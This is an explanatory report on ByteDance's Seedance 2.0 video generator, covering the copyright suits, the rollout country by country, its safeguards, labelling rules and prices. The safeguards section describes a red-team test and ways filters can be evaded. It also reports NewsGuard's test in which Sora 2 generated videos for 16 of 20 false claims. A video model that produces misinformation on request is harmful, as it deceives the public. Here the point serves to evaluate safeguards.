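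ByteDance (2026) asked the court in April to dismiss the case, arguing that the creators had suffered no injury that entitled them to sue. After the creators revised their complaint, ByteDance argued for dismissal again in its reply brief (2026) of 27 August. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 2 October. She found that the creators had plausibly alleged that they were harmed and that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that ByteDance scraped anything.

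MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) mentions MagicVideo but not Seedance. The suit could still matter to the studios if it forces ByteDance to disclose how it collects video. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reported in November that the American company Runway had failed in a similar attempt to end a scraping case in New York.

### The cases against Midjourney and MiniMax

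Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, a San Francisco company that generates images and video, in June 2025. Warner sued it in September over Batman, Bugs Bunny, Scooby-Doo and other characters. Sobhanian's *Scooby-Doo and the Case of Stolen IP* describes Warner's complaint. The court has since combined the two cases. The studios make much the same claims against Midjourney as they made against ByteDance, but without the difficulty of suing a foreign company.

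On 29 September 2026, in the studios' case against Midjourney, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved a procedure under which Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. Both sides had agreed to the procedure, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). A lawsuit against ByteDance might have given the studios similar access, allowing them to search the training data for their films instead of inferring from clips that the films were used. Getting data from servers in China would probably have been harder.

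Midjourney has also sought evidence from the studios. In June, a magistrate judge ordered them to provide some information about their own use of AI but rejected broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. In July, *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reported that Midjourney was still pressing the studios to reveal more. Such evidence could embarrass a studio that condemns unlicensed training while using models trained that way, but it would not by itself make Midjourney's copying legal.

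In August, Midjourney and the studios argued over the Supreme Court's March ruling. Midjourney wanted to narrow the case, and the studios replied that they could still sue over the intentional promotion of infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. ByteDance would probably have raised the same objection as Midjourney. None of these disputes settles whether Midjourney's training was fair use.

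MiniMax is a closer match for ByteDance because it is Chinese and makes a video generator, Hailuo. Disney, Universal and Warner sued it in California in September 2025. They cited its description of Hailuo as a Hollywood studio "in your pocket", much as Netflix later cited the #Bridgerton tags. The case was still pending in February 2026. The threats against ByteDance were more credible because the studios had already sued a Chinese AI company in an American court.

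### Japan, Europe and China

Japan opened an investigation into possible copyright infringement involving anime characters, The Decoder reported on 16 February. Its outcome is unclear. Japanese law is relatively permissive towards AI developers, allowing them to copy works for data analysis without permission if the purpose is not to enjoy the works' expression and the copying does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. A clip that closely imitates an anime character can still infringe, so Japanese studios would probably do better to challenge the clips than the training.

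European judges have disagreed about Warner's idea that a model comes "pre-loaded" with protected works. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics, because they could reproduce them. A week earlier, London's High Court had found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, since it did not store the pictures used in training. Getty Images, which brought the London case, had dropped its claim over the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. A studio suing ByteDance in Britain could have the same problem.

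Chinese courts can hear claims against ByteDance without applying Chinese law abroad, and they have already held AI companies liable for copied characters. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose service generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court ordered the company to prevent this, but refused to make it delete Ultraman from training data because another company had trained the model. A Hangzhou court later held a platform liable for contributing to infringement by users who uploaded Ultraman images and shared small add-on models that reproduced the character. An appeals court upheld that decision in December 2024.

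China's Civil Code also prohibits using technology to fake someone's likeness in violation of that person's rights, and gives voices similar protection. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan, or about $35,000, to a voice actor after companies used her recordings to make an AI voice without her consent. The awards in the Ultraman cases were much smaller, at 10,000 yuan in Guangzhou and 30,000 yuan in Hangzhou.

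## The release outside China, product by product

ByteDance planned to release Seedance 2.0 abroad in mid-March 2026, about a month after Disney's letter. Startups and larger companies would get the API through BytePlus, and consumers would get a standalone app, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026). The app may have been the existing Dreamina or a new one. Instead, consumers first got the model inside CapCut, and the business launch was delayed until April.

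### The March pause

On Saturday 14 March, the technology news site The Information reported that ByteDance had put the launch on hold because of its copyright disputes with studios and streaming platforms. The reporters, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu, cited two people with direct knowledge. ByteDance had set no new date. Its lawyers were working through possible legal problems while its engineers added safeguards. Rumours of a delay were already circulating, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*.

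ByteDance did not publicly confirm any of this. Reuters wrote in *ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report and that the company did not immediately respond. Two days later, sources close to ByteDance confirmed the pause to the Chinese business publication Caixin, but the company had still not replied to a request for comment (*ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute*, 2026).

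Reports of the pause rely entirely on anonymous sources. The evidence is still fairly strong, because two news organisations had such sources and the model did not launch in mid-March. The Information's sources also gave the reason for the pause, which helps explain why some countries got the model later than others.

The "pause" postponed Seedance 2.0's launch outside China, while people in China could keep using the model. The delay was short for consumers. CapCut offered the model in the first foreign markets by 25 March, 11 days after The Information's report. Businesses waited about a month past the planned date, until BytePlus launched it on 14 April.

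### The CapCut release

CapCut announced the wider release in a post on X on 26 March. The model came with a new feature called CapCut Video Studio, which worked on phones, desktop and the web, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes overseas after Hollywood copyright clash*. CapCut also planned to add the model to its existing editing tools. At first, only some paying users had access.

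Free Malaysia Today used the word "quietly" in its headline but did not explain it. It probably referred to how ByteDance announced the release. In February, ByteDance had promoted Seedance 2.0 in its own news release as a tool for professional directors, but in March the news came from an editing app's social media account. The release wasn't secret, though. CapCut published a long post about it, mostly on its safeguards, and The American Bazaar listed the first countries.

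CapCut's post on X listed Africa, South America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia for the release. The American Bazaar and The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) instead listed Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam.

Both lists are correct. The seven countries came first, and the post on X then announced the next step, saying that CapCut had "further expanded" the model. The four regions can't be a summary of the seven countries, because Mexico is in none of the regions and none of the seven countries is in Africa or the Middle East.

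CapCut gave no date for the first step but dated the expansion to 25 March. On the same day, according to The Next Web, ByteDance described the safety testing it had done for the release. The two steps may therefore have been very close together, which would explain why some journalists reported only one.

CapCut added more markets on 28 March, including the first in Europe, then Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April. It named no individual countries in Europe, Africa or the Middle East, so its announcements don't show whether the model had reached countries such as Germany or Nigeria. In April, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* described the European release as covering only parts of the continent.

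Subscribers in listed countries might still have had to wait. When CapCut announced the American release, it warned that "it might take some time for the model to reach everyone", No Film School reported in *Seedance 2.0*.

Within CapCut, only paying users could use Seedance 2.0, so the eligible group was much smaller than the app's total audience. The Next Web put that audience at more than 400 million people a month, while The Batch gave 736 million on mobile devices alone. Neither figure counts paying users separately.

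### Dreamina and Pippit

CapCut gave no dates for the release of Seedance 2.0 on Dreamina and Pippit. In April, the newsletter The Batch listed Dreamina's website among the ways to use the model, so Dreamina had it by then. The date for Pippit is unclear.

ByteDance later moved Dreamina on to the successor. The page Dreamina's *Text to Video Generator* advertises Seedance 2.5 as the site's new model.

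### The APIs for businesses

Volcano Engine published API prices for China on 4 March, but only ByteDance's own teams and an initial group of invited companies could use the service then, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026). The invited companies had to commit to spending at least 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. Wallstreetcn reported that some smaller businesses got round this minimum by buying as a group or by paying a company that already had access.

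On 2 April, Volcano Engine opened a public test to businesses and dropped the minimum, but newly signed teams had to pay a deposit of about 1 million yuan, which they could spend gradually on the service. TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026) also reported the test. On 14 April, Volcano Engine opened the API fully, to individuals as well as companies.

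BytePlus launched its API outside China the same day, according to CnTechPost. The service was available to business customers in more than 100 countries but not in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*. Customers paid in advance and used it through ModelArk, BytePlus's platform for AI models.

BytePlus had probably begun supplying the API to some business customers abroad before 14 April, which would make that the date of the general launch. The Decoder wrote in its undated article that it was still unclear whether Americans would ever get Seedance 2.0, which suggests that the article appeared before CapCut's American release on 7 April. Other companies were also offering the model by then or soon after, including fal, which sells access to many AI models and had it on 9 April.

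### Access in the United States

Reports conflicted on whether Americans could use Seedance 2.0 because they were about different products. CapCut sold it to American consumers from 7 April, but BytePlus did not offer it to American businesses. Resellers were a third route, and their rules changed over the year.

At first, most resellers followed BytePlus. Higgsfield offered the model to customers with a verified business email address in every region except the United States and Japan, according to its own early description. Runway, an American company that also makes its own video models, restricted it to Unlimited and Enterprise accounts outside the United States, according to No Film School's *Seedance 2.0 is Now on Runway*.

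These restrictions later loosened. Higgsfield began advertising the model as available globally, and Fast Company's *China's insane video AI model is now available in the U.S* explained how Americans could use it there. Runway's help page, *Creating with Seedance 2.0*, lists a Standard plan or higher as a requirement and doesn't mention excluding Americans. That suggests Runway dropped the rule, but the page might just omit it.

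On its *Seedance 2.0 API* page, fal offers the model to developers and businesses in any country. It also sells a version that runs entirely on computers in the United States. Any account can use this version, but customers still need separate approval to use faces or certain other protected material. The American version probably appeals to companies that don't want their scripts and unreleased footage to leave the country. By comparison, Adobe tells Firefly users that it sends their prompts and reference files to the model's provider for processing.

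American businesses may also be able to buy from BytePlus itself, which lists the model on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software. Customers there request a private offer instead of paying a fixed price. The listing, *Dreamina Seedance 2.0*, doesn't specify which countries buyers can come from, so it doesn't prove that BytePlus accepts American companies.

This is the order in which the main products became available:

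| Date in 2026 | Product | Territory | Type of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–12 February | Jimeng, then Doubao and others | China | Consumers, in stages |
| 4 March | Volcano Engine API | China | Invited companies |
| By 25 March | CapCut | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam | Some paying users |
| 25–26 March | CapCut | More of Africa, South America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia | Some paying users |
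| 28 March | CapCut | More of Africa, South America and the Middle East, and parts of Europe | Paying users |
| 31 March | CapCut | Japan | Paying users |
| 2 April | Volcano Engine API | China | Businesses, in a public test |
| Around early April | Runway | Outside the United States | Unlimited and Enterprise accounts |
| 7 April | CapCut | United States | Paying users, gradually |
| 9 April | fal | Any country, according to fal | Developers and businesses |
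| 14 April | Volcano Engine API | China | Businesses and individuals |
| 14 April | BytePlus API | More than 100 countries, without the United States | Businesses |
| By late April | Dreamina website | Not specified | Consumers |
| By 10 July | Adobe Firefly | Not specified | Firefly users |
| Later in the year | fal's version on American computers | Any country, according to fal | Developers and businesses |

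In December 2026, American consumers could use Seedance 2.0 by paying for CapCut, and American businesses could buy it from a reseller such as fal. BytePlus does not appear to have announced that it would sell the API directly to American companies, so their contracts would normally be with a reseller.

Americans had less access to Seedance 2.5. CapCut announced on 31 July that subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America would get the model. It left out the United States and does not appear to have added it since. fal was selling 2.5 by 31 July or soon afterwards, so American developers may have got it before American CapCut users did.

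### OpenAI closes Sora

On 24 March, two days before CapCut's post on X, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, which had been the best-known American video generator. OpenAI shut the app on 26 April and the API on 24 September, so businesses had six months to find a replacement.

OpenAI did not give a specific reason in its notice to users. Press reports cited cost and a shift towards coding and business products. Sora's daily users had fallen from about 1 million at launch to under 500,000, and the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run, according to The Batch. That is more than $2 per user per day, or over $60 a month. If ByteDance's costs were similar, it had a good reason to limit Seedance 2.0 to paying users.

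OpenAI's licensing agreement with Disney ended along with Sora. The Next Web presented the deal's collapse as one of the causes of the closure, while CnTechPost reported that OpenAI ended the partnership when it closed Sora. Disney lost its plan for licensed AI videos in the same week that ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, an unlicensed competitor, abroad.

The timing was probably a coincidence. ByteDance had planned a foreign launch for mid-March, and before the CapCut release it had an outside company try to break the model's safeguards. It could hardly have arranged all this in the day or two after OpenAI's announcement. Sora's closure did help ByteDance afterwards, because by the time BytePlus launched its API in April, companies that had built products on Sora knew they would have to switch to another model.

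ByteDance also had a strong commercial reason not to delay for long. Cheng reported in *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine’s MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth*, for the business site KrASIA, that the company had raised its cloud unit's 2026 sales target for AI models from 10 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 15 billion in April. Sales in 2025 were about 1.5 billion yuan.

By November, foreign customers accounted for half of Seedance's revenue, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026). An unnamed person close to Volcano Engine said foreign revenue had grown nearly fivefold in six months. Both figures cover the Seedance models together, so 2.0's revenue can't be separated out. Most of the countries in the table had access before that six-month period began, so the growth must have come mainly from causes other than new countries gaining access,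 such as more use in those countries, the release of 2.5 and the August agreement with the MPA.

### Why the United States came late

ByteDance has not explained why it released Seedance 2.0 in some countries before others, so any explanation is an inference. The main possibilities are legal risk, TikTok's position in American politics, the size of each market and a shortage of computing power.

Legal risk is the explanation with the most evidence. The Information's sources blamed the original delay on the copyright disputes, and the last two countries on CapCut's dated list were Japan and the United States, where objections had been unusually public. By 26 February, the Japanese authorities had asked ByteDance to adjust the model, according to an AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin's report. The reseller Higgsfield also excluded only those two countries in its first terms, and TikTok's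 problems in Washington are an unlikely reason for it to exclude Japan.

CapCut's American users got Seedance 2.0 only about two weeks after those in the second group of countries. ByteDance released it to them four months before reaching its agreement with the MPA, so the company did not wait for the legal risk to disappear. It may have used the two weeks to test its safeguards in countries where a failure was less likely to lead to an American lawsuit.

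Legal risk could also explain why BytePlus held back longer than CapCut. In CapCut, ByteDance controls the whole product, from uploading to the label on the finished clip. An API customer builds its own product, which gives ByteDance less control over how people use the model. Selling through an American reseller puts another company between ByteDance and the user, but it wouldn't necessarily protect ByteDance from legal claims.

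TikTok's position gave ByteDance another reason for caution, but politics was probably not its main concern. A 2024 law had required the company to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and it had completed a joint venture with American investors only in January 2026. In mid-March, two senators wrote to ByteDance telling it to shut Seedance 2.0 down. Three weeks later, it released the model in CapCut and kept its cloud service closed. If politics had been the main concern, ByteDance would probably have kept the model out of CapCut, a popular app that briefly went offline in the United States along with TikTok in January 2025, and worried less about a cloud service that few voters have heard of.

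The Next Web took the absence of the United States and India as caution about ByteDance's two most complex regulatory markets. That explanation makes sense for India, which banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020. It is less convincing as a general rule, because Europe also regulates technology companies strictly and CapCut reached parts of it on 28 March, before Japan. CapCut didn't name those parts, though, so they could have been outside the European Union.

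Market size partly explains where CapCut started. The first seven countries have a combined population of about 950 million, enough to test the model on a large and varied group of users. But a company trying to earn money as fast as possible would have released a paid product in the United States and Japan, where more people can afford a subscription, before releasing it in Africa.

A shortage of computing power would explain why CapCut released the model in stages and only to paying users. Runway also had trouble keeping up with demand, and stopped offering 1080p clips in its unlimited mode to keep waiting times down. Adding the United States in the first week could have brought in more users than ByteDance's computers could handle. But a shortage doesn't explain why Japan came after several much poorer regions, or why BytePlus excluded one country from a prepaid API.

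CapCut's announcement of 31 July covered two models. The image generator Seedream 5.0 Pro was available in the United States immediately, but the video generator Seedance 2.5 was not. Both models belonged to the same company, ran in the same app and came out in the same political climate. TikTok's problems and the size of the American market therefore can't explain the difference by themselves, and the reason must have had something to do with video.

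That leaves legal risk and computing power as the best explanations for 2.5's absence from the United States. The studios had complained far more about Seedance than about Seedream, and ByteDance may not have wanted to release a stronger video model in Hollywood's home market just before signing its agreement with the MPA. Video also takes much more computing power than still images, so ByteDance may have had only enough capacity to offer Americans the image model. CapCut does not appear to have added the United States soon after the agreement, which suggests that copyright was not the only obstacle.

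## The safeguards and how far they hold

CapCut's foreign users got a more restricted product than the one people in China had tried in the first days of February. CapCut blocked real faces in uploads and the unauthorised generation of protected characters, and it put an invisible watermark in the finished videos. The app already marked AI content with visible labels and Content Credentials, a signed record of how a file was made.

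An outside firm, working with ByteDance's safety and intellectual property teams, tried to break the safeguards before the release, a practice known as red-teaming. CapCut did not name the firm or publish how many attempts it made, what share succeeded or which faults ByteDance fixed. The test is evidence that ByteDance looked for weaknesses, but it does not show how many remained. ByteDance also has not published error rates for its filters or a list of the characters they cover.

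### Real faces

A face check on uploads usually has two stages. One program finds the faces in a picture or in frames from a clip, and another estimates whether each face belongs to a real person or an invented one. ByteDance has not described its own check, but the second stage is probably harder. Software has found faces reliably for years, but a good AI portrait now has much the same skin, hair and lighting as a photograph.

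If ByteDance makes the check stricter, fewer real people will get through, but more invented faces will be refused. Wrong refusals do happen. APIYI warns its customers that the system may classify an AI-generated model as "possibly containing a real person". The customer then has to register the picture in a library of approved files and wait for it to become active.

A ban on uploading any real face means ByteDance doesn't have to work out whether a face is famous or whether its owner agreed. But it also stops honest users from uploading photographs of themselves. An upload ban doesn't stop requests that only name an actor, so ByteDance has to catch those by checking the prompt or the finished clip.

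CapCut's list of launch restrictions mentions real faces but not real voices, although the model accepts recordings and ByteDance had suspended its face-to-voice feature in China. CapCut's general rules do forbid using someone's likeness without permission.

### Protected characters

The simplest character filter searches the prompt for names on a list. A more capable one also checks pictures. A neural network converts each picture into a long list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar numbers, and the software compares these with the numbers for stored images of protected characters. Engineers choose how close a match must be before the software blocks the picture. If they accept looser matches, the filter can also block original characters that share a feature with a protected one, such as a red cape. ByteDance has not said which of these methods it uses.

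*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), a technical report on filters for still images, measured refusals separately for prompts that named a subject and prompts that only described it or gave keywords. It also divided the subjects into superheroes, cartoon characters, video game characters, company logos and celebrities. A test of Seedance would need similar categories, because a filter could stop every request for "Batman" and still fail to catch many prompts that describe him without naming him.

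CapCut said it would improve its filter through monitoring, users' reports and direct work with rights holders. This approach probably helps large studios most. Disney can supply pictures of hundreds of characters and has lawyers to follow up, while an independent illustrator may learn about a copy only after someone has posted it.

### Labels, credentials and watermarks

CapCut's three marks don't stop anyone from making a clip. They help people find out later that AI made it.

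| Mark | Who can detect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Any viewer | Viewers may overlook it, and it can be lost in editing |
| Content Credentials | Anyone with compatible software | Some websites and apps discard the data when they process a file |
| Invisible watermark | Anyone with the right detector | Heavy alteration can weaken the signal |

Content Credentials follow an industry standard called C2PA. When CapCut exports a clip, it can record that AI made the clip and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs both with a secret digital key. Another program can use a matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the clip has changed since. A missing credential proves very little, because most real footage has none.

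Microsoft, Google and Adobe support the standard, which dates from 2021. ByteDance began working with C2PA in 2024 to label AI-generated content on TikTok automatically, according to tech360.tv. A Seedance clip that reaches TikTok with its credentials intact can therefore get a label even if the person posting it doesn't mention AI.

Software adds an invisible watermark by making many tiny changes to the picture or sound itself. The changes follow a hidden pattern, which a detector looks for across the whole clip. Because the signal is spread out, it can survive compression that would destroy the credentials. ByteDance is not the only developer to use one. *LPM 1.0* (2026) describes a model that animates characters, whose videos also carry invisible watermarks that separate software was trained to recognise.

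CapCut said the watermark would help it identify Seedance clips and act against them even after people had shared or altered them elsewhere. ByteDance can remove a clip from its own services, but it would have to ask X to remove one posted there. CapCut has not said whether the watermark identifies the account that made the clip, which would let it suspend the right user, or whether fact-checkers can use the watermark detector.

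### One request through the checks

Suppose a bakery owner in Punta Arenas, in southern Chile, wants a 10-second advertisement featuring her baker, Elsa. The owner types "Elsa carries a tray of warm bread through the snow, singing" and uploads a photograph of the baker.

CapCut blocks prompts that violate its policies, so the first check is on the text. This check could block a harmless prompt about an ordinary person named Elsa singing in the snow. A simple list of names would stop it because Elsa is also the queen in Disney's *Frozen*. A filter that considered the whole sentence might rate the prompt as even more likely to be about the character, since she sings in the snow too. The opposite mistake is to accept a prompt that describes a protected character without the name.

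If the prompt passes, CapCut checks the photograph. It should refuse it because it shows a real face, even though the baker has agreed to appear. The owner replaces the photograph with her nephew's cartoon of Elsa. The software must then detect whether the drawing shows a protected character, and it could miss a character that isn't in ByteDance's collection.

The model then makes the clip, and CapCut's software reviews it before the owner can see it. This check matters even for honest users, because the model may have learned to associate the name with Disney's character and could add a blonde plait and an ice-blue dress that the owner didn't ask for. CapCut would be right to block that clip. But if the baker really has a blonde plait, the same filter may reject an accurate cartoon of her. It may also miss a resemblance that comes from the costume, song and story together if no single frame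 closely matches the film.

If the clip passes and the owner posts it on TikTok with its credentials, TikTok can label it automatically. A customer might then send it to a friend through a messaging app that discards the credentials, and the friend might post it on another site. The watermark may still be there, but ByteDance has to find the copy before it can check. That delay is harmless for a bread advertisement, but a fake video of a disaster could reach most of its viewers before anyone ran the detector.

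### What a 1% error rate would mean

As an illustration, suppose users make a million requests a day, and the checks together miss 1% of infringing requests and wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate ones. The number of each kind of error depends heavily on how many users ask for protected material.

| Infringing share of requests | Infringing clips let through per day | Legitimate requests refused per day | Share of all refusals that are wrong |
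|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1% |

In the middle row, users make 100,000 infringing requests a day. The filter stops 99,000, so ByteDance could truthfully call it 99% effective, but it still lets 1,000 through, or about 30,000 a month. The studios could fill a legal complaint with a tiny fraction of these.

The top row is the worst for creators, because half of the people the filter refuses have done nothing wrong. This happens because legitimate requests far outnumber infringing ones. If ByteDance loosened the filter to help these people, more infringing clips would get through.

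Several checks in a row can work better than one. If the prompt check and the final check each missed 10% of infringing requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. In practice some mistakes are related, since a character missing from ByteDance's records could pass both checks. Users can also try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once.

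### Consent from real people

BytePlus also filters for copyrighted content and bans realistic faces as source material. But approved customers can choose from a library of more than 10,000 virtual people or get explicit permission from a real person, according to The Decoder.

The virtual people suit an advertiser who needs a convincing customer and doesn't mind who it is. They are less useful to a film-maker who has already cast an actor. Yingtu, a blog that covers AI video tools, describes the permission process for that case:

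1. The customer's account creates an invitation for the actor.
2. The actor confirms and passes a check that they are a real person.
3. The customer uploads pictures or clips of the actor for approval.
4. The customer receives an asset ID, a code that stands for the approved material, and uses it in requests to the model.

The actor check is a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph or recording. APIYI, whose service uses Volcano Engine's system, requires the person appearing in the video to complete the check once. When a customer uploads a new picture later, the software compares the face with the one it first verified, according to ComfyUI, a program for building image and video workflows. If the faces match, the customer can use the picture without another liveness check.

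This is much stronger evidence of consent than a box the customer ticks. It would normally stop someone who has only a photograph of Tom Cruise. But the actor passes the check once and the customer can reuse the material, so the check alone doesn't show that the actor approved each script. An actor who agreed to advertise shoes might later find their double advertising loans. A contract could forbid this, and good records would help to prove a breach. *LPM 1.0* recommends keeping logs that link every generated video to the authorised reference material.

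The face checks can also be wrong. They might accept a lookalike or reject the real actor after he grows a beard.

According to tech360.tv, the restrictions abroad matched those ByteDance had set in China in February, after users there complained about pornographic deepfakes and invasions of privacy. Hollywood's objections were therefore not the only reason for the face block.

| | CapCut abroad | BytePlus | Jimeng and Doubao in China |
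|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads with real faces | Blocked at launch | Blocked without verified permission | Blocked from 9 February |
| Real people who consent | No exception announced at launch | Approved actors | Users themselves, after a live check |
| Ready-made virtual people | None announced at launch | More than 10,000 | None announced with the February limits |
| Protected characters | Filters | Filters | Stronger safeguards promised in February |
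| Marks on finished clips | Visible label, Content Credentials, invisible watermark | Content Credentials | Visible and hidden labels under Chinese law |

It is unclear whether CapCut kept its full block on real faces for Seedance 2.5. Its July announcement of the model repeats the character filters and the three marks, and limits use to people over 16. It also forbids non-consensual sexual content and the unauthorised use of a likeness, but doesn't mention a ban on uploads with real faces. API customers have the same restrictions on real faces in 2.5 as in 2.0, according to APIYI.

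### China's labelling rules

China already required labels on AI-generated content when Seedance 2.0 came out. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 September that year. They apply both to ByteDance's apps that generate AI videos, such as Jimeng and Doubao, and to Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, which distributes videos.

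An app that generates a realistic video has to show a visible label at the start of the video and a notice near the player. Under the accompanying technical standard, the label's letters must be at least 5% as tall as the shorter side of the picture, or 36 pixels on a 720p clip, and the label must stay visible for at least two seconds. The app must also add a hidden label to the file's data with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage invisible watermarks but do not require them.

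Douyin and other platforms have to check the files that users upload. What they tell viewers depends on the evidence:

- If the file has a hidden label, the platform marks the video as AI-generated.
- If it has no hidden label but the user declares that AI made it, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds other signs of AI, it marks the video as suspected AI content.

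Film-makers can ask for a clip without the visible label. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, and must then keep records for at least six months. The hidden label stays in the file. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

An older regulation on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, covers consent. It requires any service that lets users edit someone's face or voice to prompt those users to inform that person and get separate consent. The live check in Jimeng and Doubao is stricter, because ByteDance verifies the person instead of relying on the user's word.

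In March, The Next Web suggested that CapCut's watermark and credentials anticipated the EU's AI Act, which was then due to require machine-readable marks from August 2026.

### Evidence from tests

The first public evidence on CapCut's filters was unfavourable but limited. At the end of March, The Next Web cited reports from unnamed industry observers that users could still generate "likeness-adjacent" characters, which evoke a real person or a copyrighted figure without exactly reproducing them. The article gave no success rate. Some of these characters may have been legal, since copyright doesn't protect every resemblance, so a studio and a judge might disagree about whether the filter had failed.

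There were signs of improvement by August. The film industry site Deadline reported research in which Seedance 2.5, the successor to Seedance 2.0, blocked attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property, according to WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*. The headline of PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* mentions deepfakes of Cruise and Pitt among the blocked material. WorldPing's brief doesn't give the number of attempts or the refusal rate, and tests of Seedance 2.5 can't show how well Seedance 2.0 blocked such requests in the spring. ByteDance added more safeguards in August after its dispute with the MPA, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026).

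Filters for Hollywood characters do little against invented news, such as the fake crisis footage that Liang and colleagues made with Seedance 2.0. A video of a made-up flood need not include a famous character or a recognisable face. CapCut forbids harmful misinformation, but to enforce that rule its software has to classify a scene as fiction, satire or a lie, which often depends on the caption someone adds later.

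Safeguards on video generators can fail badly, as a test of OpenAI's Sora 2 showed. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Sora* that NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, asked Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 false claims. It produced 16, including videos for claims that had started in Russian disinformation operations. Twenty prompts are too few to estimate precisely how often Sora 2 would comply. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The result isn't direct evidence about Seedance, whose filters are different, but running the same 20 prompts on CapCut would be a useful test.

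### Misuse after the release

Labels can fail even when they are still on the video. In June 2025, a clip of a motorcyclist falling into a flooded pothole in Mexico City as a reporter looked on went viral as real television news. It had the logo of Google's Veo in the corner and carried Google's invisible watermark, according to Annie Lab's *False* (2025), a fact-check from a project at the University of Hong Kong. The watermark helped confirm the clip's origin, but only after the clip had fooled people. Annie Lab also found that a video of a burning new car spread as real footage even though its creator had labelled it as synthetic on Douyin. Neither fact-check links its clip to Seedance.

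Misuse of Seedance 2.0 since March is hard to measure because fact-checkers can often establish that AI made a video without being able to tell which model did it, especially if the visible label and credentials are gone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news reports about AI into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could. The OECD's *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* classes the CapCut release as a hazard because the news coverage described concerns but no actual harm. AI produced that classification from press articles at the time of the release, so it is weak evidence about the months that followed.

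ByteDance is in a better position to find out. It could run its watermark detector on a random sample of TikTok videos, count the Seedance clips without a visible label, and have people check how many of them were deceptive or copied a protected character. The count would miss clips on other sites and any that had lost the watermark, but it would give a minimum figure. ByteDance does not appear to have published such a figure.

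## Prices, computing limits and use in production

ByteDance charges businesses for Seedance 2.0 by the token, a unit that measures how much video the model processes. In March, Volcano Engine set the Chinese price at 46 yuan per million tokens, or 28 yuan if the customer supplies a video to edit, according to TechNode (2026). A 15-second clip takes about 308,880 tokens, so it costs about 14 yuan ($2), or just under 1 yuan per second.

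Customers abroad who buy from resellers pay about twice as much. Higgsfield charged $0.30 per second at 720p with sound, and $0.24 for the Fast version, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported in April. fal charges almost the same.

BytePlus's price for Seedance 2.0 is probably close to the price in China. For Seedance 2.5, BytePlus charges $10.70 per million tokens, according to the reseller CometAPI, and fal charges twice as much, $21.40. If fal also doubles BytePlus's price for 2.0, which fal sells at $14 per million tokens, BytePlus charges about $7, or 15 cents per second.

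| Seller and version | Price per second | 15-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano Engine, 2.0 at 720p | about $0.14 | about $2.10 |
| fal, 2.0 Fast at 720p | $0.24 | $3.63 |
| fal, 2.0 at 720p | $0.30 | $4.55 |
| fal, 2.0 at 1080p | $0.68 | $10.23 |
| BytePlus, 2.5 at 720p | $0.23 | $3.47 |
| fal, 2.5 at 720p | $0.47 | $7.10 |

The 1080p price and fal's price for Seedance 2.5 come from fal's *Seedance 2.5 vs. Seedance 2.0*. Editing a video can still cost more despite its lower rate. BytePlus's five-second examples for Seedance 2.5 cost $1.16 without an uploaded video and $1.24 to $4.84 with one, probably because the customer also pays for the tokens in the upload.

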